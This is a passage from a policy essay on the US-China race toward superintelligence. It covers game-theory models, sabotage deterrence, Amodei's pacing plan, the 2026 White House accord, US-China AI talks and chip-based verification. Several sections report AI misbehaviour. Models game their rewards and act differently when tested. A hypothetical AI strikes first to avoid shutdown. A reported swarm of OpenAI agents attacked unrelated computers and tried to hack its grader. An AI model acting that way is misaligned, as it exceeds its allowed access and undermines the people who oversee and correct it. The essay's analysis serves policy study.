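|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 7 | 1 |
| Country races | 10 × (1 − r) | 2 |

If *r* is 10 percent, racing alone is worth 9, which beats the 7 from mutual restraint. The country should then race whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 50 percent, racing alone is worth only 5. With these numbers, the country should hold back if it thinks there is a better than one in three chance that its rival will too.

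Beliefs about danger can therefore matter as much as trust. Suppose the Chinese government thought the risk was 50 percent and the American government thought it was 10 percent. The United States would race regardless of what China did. China, expecting this, would race too, even though it would have accepted a mutual slowdown. A credible account of the risks that both governments accepted could change the result, even if relations between them did not improve.

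*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The numbers above illustrate how that might happen, but the outcome depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the competition to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. It starts by assuming that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally and put their survival first, two assumptions that could justify a race.

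If those assumptions are true, they also apply to the rival. A state that expects to be at its enemy's mercy has a strong reason to attack before the enemy finishes, so a race makes war between great powers more likely. It also gives developers less time to learn how to control their systems, which makes them more likely to lose control. Even winning without a war or a loss of control would be dangerous for a democracy, because a few people at home would hold enormous power. A country that raced to protect its security and freedom would therefore put both at risk. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries can and should cooperate to control superintelligence.

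The argument's main weakness is that it works only against people who accept the strong version of both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to give the leader a useful but limited advantage can still want to be ahead, and the rival would have less reason to start a war over it. Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that a preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless.

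But some influential people hold the strong version, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If Chinese leaders believed the same about an American victory, they would have the motive that Katzke and Futerman describe.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into three: a country could lose the race, it could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. The last danger is new because earlier weapons, such as battleships and missiles, had no aims of their own.

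The risk of defeat is the weakest of the critics' reasons not to race. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States, but the United States might be even more likely to lose if it stays out. The critics' better argument is that China does not yet seem to be racing for superintelligence. If so, the United States can slow down without immediately losing, and racing publicly could persuade China to join in.

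They argue that a race could lead to war even if nobody sets out to conquer the world, because it would speed up military AI and leave less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to machines for fear of losing its weapons in a first strike, much as the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called "dead hand". Leaders could also be quicker to fire if they feared that AI might find every submarine or missile launcher, even if it could not. Taiwan makes these risks worse because the two countries already disagree about its status and because it makes many of the world's advanced chips.

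Developers could lose control of an AI system because it pursues a goal they did not intend. They often train models by rewarding results, and capable models find unintended ways to earn the reward. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a second security dilemma could then develop between people and machines. People might want to shut down a system before it grew too strong, and a system that predicted this would have a reason to act first.

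Racing adds to the danger by taking time and money from research into these problems, making companies more secretive and discouraging the two countries from working on them together. It also increases the number of developers who might make a bad decision. When several developers each judge whether a system is safe, the one who most underestimates the danger goes ahead. If each of ten developers independently has a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

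Aschenbrenner answers that a "healthy lead" would let the United States pause to make its systems safe and then oversee an international safety agreement. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first, that it would then accept American terms, and that the United States would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. They find little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

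Aschenbrenner argues that American restraint alone will not prevent a disaster if China or a careless company carries on, and this is still hard to answer. Rendall and colleagues recognise that restrictions may fail in the long run, and put more hope in joint safety research. Such research would help whoever won the race, so it would be worth doing even for a government that intended to win.

### The threat of sabotage

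Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to prevent a reckless race in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, which issued its final report in 2021, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. They fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

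Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its computers, and finally bomb its data centres. Large AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect, so each country would hold back, knowing it could not expect to finish one against its rivals' wishes.

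Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney answered in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". The central difficulty is knowing when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but large training runs look much alike, and AI research may speed up so gradually that no single moment justifies an attack. A government that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting without it could start a war over a minor advance.

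Sabotage may also achieve too little. In 2009 and 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Iran replaced them and later had many more. A developer whose training run failed could likewise restart it from a saved copy. And if countries expected sabotage, they would hide or bury their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

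Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, so the rivals should agree on limits in advance. That is a good reason to discuss which actions would provoke a response, but a weak reason to rely on the threat of sabotage.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics quickly accused the signers of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, of showing off their virtue and of being naive about China. Others asked why the companies wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

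In September, Amodei (2026) proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

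He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He likened studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now use extra time to learn how to prevent such behaviour.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

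1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. They would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
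3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China, that both sides can verify.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would take the first step without waiting for others. He also argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Until China joins in, keeping that lead limits the second step, because American companies can slow down by no more than the time they are ahead. They are currently ahead by about seven to nine months, which is less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would help so much, and they could use those months only once.

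American companies may be able to slow down for a little longer than their lead suggests. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation accounts for about half of what keeps Chinese companies as close as they are. If American companies released stronger models more slowly, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The gap would still shrink, but by less than a month for each month of American delay.

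### The replies

Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, answering that the United States is "leading China, and all others" and will continue to, according to Rendall and colleagues. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before Xi Jinping's visit that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

But his administration has been willing to stop particular models. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported in the summer that the administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The government evidently accepts that some risks justify an interruption, but it disagrees with Amodei about whether the general pace of AI development is one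 of them.

Other critics doubt that a lead can do what Amodei wants. People in Washington could not tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, and a government that never considers its lead large enough will never slow down and give up part of it. Chinese officials complain that Amodei asks China to cooperate while urging the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips.

People who want a full stop think the plan does too little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful models, and others now want a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence. In their view, Amodei is asking permission to keep building something he considers dangerous. His company would also benefit from a common speed limit, because it is one of the leaders and such limits tend to keep the leaders ahead. That interest is a good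 reason to want outsiders to set and check the limits, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of voluntary commitments that is milder than any of these proposals. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

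The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the rest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", something OpenAI's agents had done.

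Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Serious outside audits could still give companies some assurance that rivals are not cutting corners. The accord also leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law.

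Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

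The limit on recursive self-improvement is the most interesting of the five because the argument that a small lead could become decisive depends on AI rapidly improving itself. If both countries prevented that, each would lose less by coming second and have less reason to fear the other's success. The limit would provide more time and might also lower what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. But it would be easy to evade, because companies already use AI in ordinary research and nobody has drawn a clear line between such use and full self-improvement.

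### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since. Officials then prepared separate talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, who analyzes Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

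The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to be more ambitious. It did not expect a treaty, but it wanted them to share their worries about losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. It argued that recent incidents had created an opportunity for such talks, and that ignoring it would be more foolish than trying.

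Xi came to Washington on September 24. The next day, the White House announced two results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The first is a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in which the countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The second is a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the text quoted in The Korea Times.

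The Chinese account puts more weight on the principle of cooperation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi said the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He said they could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said both leaders had agreed on the last point, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

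Neither government agreed to slow down, accept limits on its models or allow inspections of its data centres. Trump and Xi met again in November but announced few results. Amodei still praised the incident channel, which could be more useful than it sounds.

Suppose a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into systems they weren't supposed to access. The Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether this was an accident or the start of an attack. The American government might not know either until the AI company told it. If the two governments had a working channel, American officials could say that the agents were out of control, share technical details and help stop them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after their messages had travelled slowly during the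 Cuban missile crisis.

A hotline is useful only if both sides answer it and believe what they hear. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the hotline to blame the attack on an out-of-control AI. The hotline can reduce the risk of accidental war, but it gives neither country a reason to develop its next model more slowly.

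### How compliance could be checked

An agreement to slow down would need better evidence of compliance than a phone call. Amodei's embedded evaluators are one source. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated OpenAI's incident in August, and evaluators with employee-like access could also see whether a company was keeping its promises about training. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators who enter by invitation can lose access after an unwelcome finding. A law could fix this in the United States, but it is much harder to imagine the American government letting Chinese evaluators work inside Anthropic, or China letting American ones work inside DeepSeek.

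Governments could instead begin by monitoring chips and the buildings that house them. The largest training runs have used about 100,000 chips, which need roughly 150 megawatts including cooling, more power than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. The first Soviet–American agreement to limit nuclear arms, signed in 1972, also relied on satellites, because neither side would accept inspectors. Regular inspections of missile sites began only after a 1987 treaty.

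Satellites cannot show what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that chips keep tamper-resistant records of their work. A chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would give inspectors a description of the whole training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of it and check that the fingerprints matched, without the developer having to publish the model.

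Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips to break the rules, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the misused chips. The sample would include only chips that the inspectors know about, so to find secret data centres, governments would also need sales records, spies and employees willing to report violations. China's shortage of chips would make a hidden frontier project there easier to notice.

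Better software would gradually weaken these checks. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halves every six months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in three years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips fairly easily, but 1,600 would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. Rendall and colleagues warn that developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chip-based verification could therefore support a slowdown of a few years, which is roughly what Amodei wants, but probably not a permanent ban.

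China would also need a reason to accept inspections. If both countries slowed down equally, China would be agreeing to remain second while American chip controls continued. One possible bargain would let China buy more American chips if they carried monitoring equipment and inspectors could check them. Many American officials would oppose this because it would shrink their country's advantage in compute. But the United States may not be able to offer this bargain for long, since it can build monitoring into Nvidia's chips but not into Huawei's.

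## Who uses the race argument, and for what

American officials often cite the fear of losing to China as a reason not to slow AI down. Companies also cite it when they ask for defence contracts, more electricity, looser copyright law or freedom from state rules, and many would make a lot of money if officials agreed. Their financial interest doesn't show that the argument is wrong, so the claims need checking, especially the claim that regulation would give China the lead.

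### From Facebook to the Pentagon

Executives were already using the argument in 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

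Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument to oppose regulation in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, his notes contained the reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies, as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, when he jogged around Tiananmen Square.

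Defence suppliers wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. This cannot have been true of total spending, since private investors put nearly nine times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI that year. On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan.

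Two weeks later Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", according to *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025). Palantir has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022. Both companies plainly had a financial interest in how worried the Pentagon was about China, though Wang's testimony can't explain Scale's deal, which came before it.

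When the White House collected suggestions for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, companies used the race argument to support a range of requests. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in asking for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic warned that a shortage of electricity could force American developers to move abroad. The final plan gave companies much of what they wanted, but the administration already favoured fast construction and light regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the submissions influenced it.

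AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how companies first used the race argument mainly to resist rules on competition and privacy, and now also use it to ask for public support. The combination is odd because they want the government to treat AI as vital to national security but regulate it lightly.

### The same premise, opposite policies

Anthropic wants tighter chip controls because it thinks an American lead could be decisive. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stricter controls. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more of it. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames poorly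 explained export controls for pushing other countries towards local suppliers and giving China an opening.

These positions mostly match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia earns money from every chip it exports, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers who need them. But the two companies also disagree about facts that the race argument doesn't settle, mainly whether selling American chips to China helps Chinese AI developers more than withholding them helps Huawei.

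Politicians who favour regulation also use the race argument. Democrats in Congress have argued that well-designed safeguards would help the United States lead. President Biden said in his farewell address that AI needed safeguards and that America, not China, must lead its development.

### How well the argument works in Washington

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it, though the fights over AI regulation suggest that she was exaggerating.

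In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models according to their size and cost rather than how people used them.

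The next year Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Advertisements for the ban warned against letting China get the upper hand, according to Lawfare. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Trump then tried to discourage state laws by executive order, and the Commerce Department was to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. David Sacks defends the administration's position by saying that 50 different sets of rules would jeopardise America's lead, in WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

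The argument was more successful in May 2026. Trump had planned to sign an order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. He called it off hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

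Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks had lobbied Trump against the order, as had Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, who were both developing advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) describes technology companies as broadly in favour of testing. A few people with access to the president therefore influenced the decision more than the industry's general opinion did. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies did sign the voluntary White House accord in September.

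Some of the industry's campaigning targets voters instead. A political committee called Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* cites a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat. Experts told Semafor it was far-fetched to think that China was meaningfully driving American opposition to data centres.

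In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Fear of China had evidently not persuaded these voters to leave AI to the companies. But members of both parties still want tighter chip controls, so Congress may become stricter with the companies without becoming less worried about China.

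### Whether American companies invented the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, makes the best-known case that the race is largely an American story. "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which he circulated in May 2025, concludes that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

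Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke summarise the argument in The Wire China. They compare what American executives and officials say about China with Chinese plans, investments and expert opinion, and find little sign of a Chinese race to AGI. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against oversight. They add that these companies seldom mention the general AI law that China's government began work on in 2023, or the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes that leading Chinese experts launched in February 2025.

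This is good evidence that companies repeat a claim about China that public Chinese documents do not support, but weaker evidence that companies created the belief. Officials had their own reasons for alarm after China's State Council published its 2017 plan. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, attributes the narrative largely to government figures and policy commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Industry and policy circles overlap, since a former chief executive of Google led the commission that warned Congress in 2021.

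Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He and Loke consider some rivalry in AI inevitable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him accepting that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The "fiction" in his title is the claim that China is already racing for that lasting advantage.

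Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies with earlier groups that had privileged information, a narrow interest in confrontation and a habit of exaggerating foreign threats. The US Air Force, for example, exaggerated the threat from Soviet missiles in the 1950s. AI companies know more than officials about their own models, but they have no similar advantage in judging what Chinese leaders intend.

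### What self-interest can and cannot show

The best defence of the companies is that their claims about China may be true whatever their motives, just as a locksmith who warns of burglars may be right. Some advocates of the race view have also accepted costs for it. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, although this also made it harder for rivals to distil its models. The Biden administration's decision in 2022 to limit chip sales to China, despite the cost to Nvidia, is hard to explain by corporate influence alone.

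The rivalry is also older than the lobbying, and the United States had already acted on it for reasons unrelated to AI companies. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan after China fired missiles into the sea nearby. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers that American officials linked to nuclear weapons research.

The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, and that its article draws on a paper its editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. These ties are no reason to dismiss the article, which also criticizes Anthropic's influence.

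Claims about the race are better judged by whether people who don't share the speaker's interest can check them. Government testers and independent researchers have measured the gap between American and Chinese models, and American security agencies have supported the companies' complaints about distillation. But nobody has produced evidence of the secret Chinese project that Altman described in 2017.

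### The comparison with the fear of Japan

Kerry McInerney examines the language of the race argument in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a 2024 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. During 2022 and 2023 McInerney set up daily Google alerts for phrases such as "China US AI competition", picked out relevant articles, mostly from American media, and analysed how they described the two countries.

McInerney found that some Americans described the race as a contest between civilisations. A journalist who had worked with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence traced China's advantage in data to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" of its citizens. In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, suggested that the US military would use AI more ethically because American society is "Judeo-Christian". Negotiation looks almost pointless if the conflict comes from ancient culture rather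 than particular policies.

McInerney compares this language with the American fear of Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982 two white men who worked or had worked in Detroit's car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death. They had reportedly blamed people like him for lost jobs. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so fear of communism can't explain that hostility. McInerney sees a later parallel in the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 percent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

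The article shows that influential people used such language, but not how common it was, because McInerney chose the examples for their relevance rather than at random. It also doesn't show that talk of an AI race caused the prosecutions. The China Initiative covered many fields besides AI, and the Chinese government does recruit spies. The history is still a good reason to direct criticism at particular acts of the Chinese government, such as its surveillance in Xinjiang, and not to treat Chinese people as its agents.

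### Whether dropping rules makes a country safer

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, asks whether deregulation would work even if the two countries were racing. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. This belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and the extra speed makes a country safer than the rules would have. Abiri tests these assumptions against company submissions, official speeches, AI statistics and earlier research on regulation.

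Abiri's main evidence that leads do not last is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But a percentage gap in Arena ratings is weak evidence of how long a lead lasts. The record of fast copying is better evidence that leads are short, though that pattern could change if AI research speeds up.

Abiri argues that rules need not slow innovation, relying partly on research that has generally found environmental regulation to have small effects on competitiveness. Car makers, however, could meet pollution limits by building a different engine, and nobody knows whether AI developers can make their systems safe as easily. Abiri also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. But the United States, which has no general AI law, attracts far more private AI investment than China, though investors have many other reasons to choose it.

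Abiri's argument about security is stronger. Rules that prevent a model from helping terrorists make a weapon protect the country that adopts them, whichever country is ahead. Removing such rules could also encourage the rival to do the same, which explains Abiri's title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. There is a little evidence of this effect. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the American plan for "global dominance" made it harder for people in China to argue for safeguards.

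### AI rules in China and the United States

American companies sometimes speak as if China had no AI rules. In fact, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public faces more checks before launch than it would in the United States:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch of a chatbot | Security assessment and registration | No general approval |
| Political content | Must follow "core socialist values" | No equivalent rule for the public market |
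| Labels on AI-generated content | Required nationally since September 2025 | Some state rules |
| Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Mostly voluntary standards | No general federal law; California requires published safety plans and incident reports |

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under a technical standard published the next year, companies must test that a model refuses at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Much of this effort goes into censorship, so stricter rules do not necessarily make Chinese AI safer from the dangers that worry Ó hÉigeartaigh or Amodei.

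The Chinese government softened these rules before adopting them. It dropped a blanket licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies could not realistically meet, according to Abiri, and it applied the rules only to services offered to the public. Abiri thinks competition with the United States was one reason, but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial because the government's deliberations are secret.

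The rules did delay some products. The Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. But by the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. Chinese models have also stayed within months of the best American ones, even though China has far less compute, which makes it hard to believe that any serious regulation loses the race. China might have been closer without the rules, but its shortage of chips explains the gap much better.

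Sudden political intervention probably did more harm. Starting in late 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and investigated other technology companies. Investors lost huge sums, partly because they couldn't predict which company would be next. This supports Abiri's claim that uncertainty can cost companies more than clear rules do.

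American rules have had less time to show any effect. California's SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill, took effect in January 2026. American companies have kept releasing frontier models since then, and their lead over China is about as large as before. But the law mainly requires companies to publish safety plans, which several of them already did, so this is little evidence of what stricter rules would do.

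The White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to its model Mythos, according to Kahn, and later pressed it to disable two newer models. A company facing such interventions may want a law simply to know what it must do. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would require the largest developers to have safety plans and independent audits every six months. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

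How far a rule would set the United States back depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If the government tested every new model for 90 days before release, Americans would get each one up to three months later, but developers could work on the next one in the meantime, so the delays would not add up. The delay would be shorter for companies that already hold back their best models for months. Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to distil the new models.

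A rule that slowed research would shrink the American lead further every year. If American developers worked 5 percent more slowly and nothing else changed, they would lose about 0.6 months of their lead each year, so a seven-month lead would last more than 11 years. If they worked at half speed, it would last 14 months. People who say that regulation will lose the race therefore need to say which rule they mean and how much it would slow research. The companies rarely do this in their public arguments.
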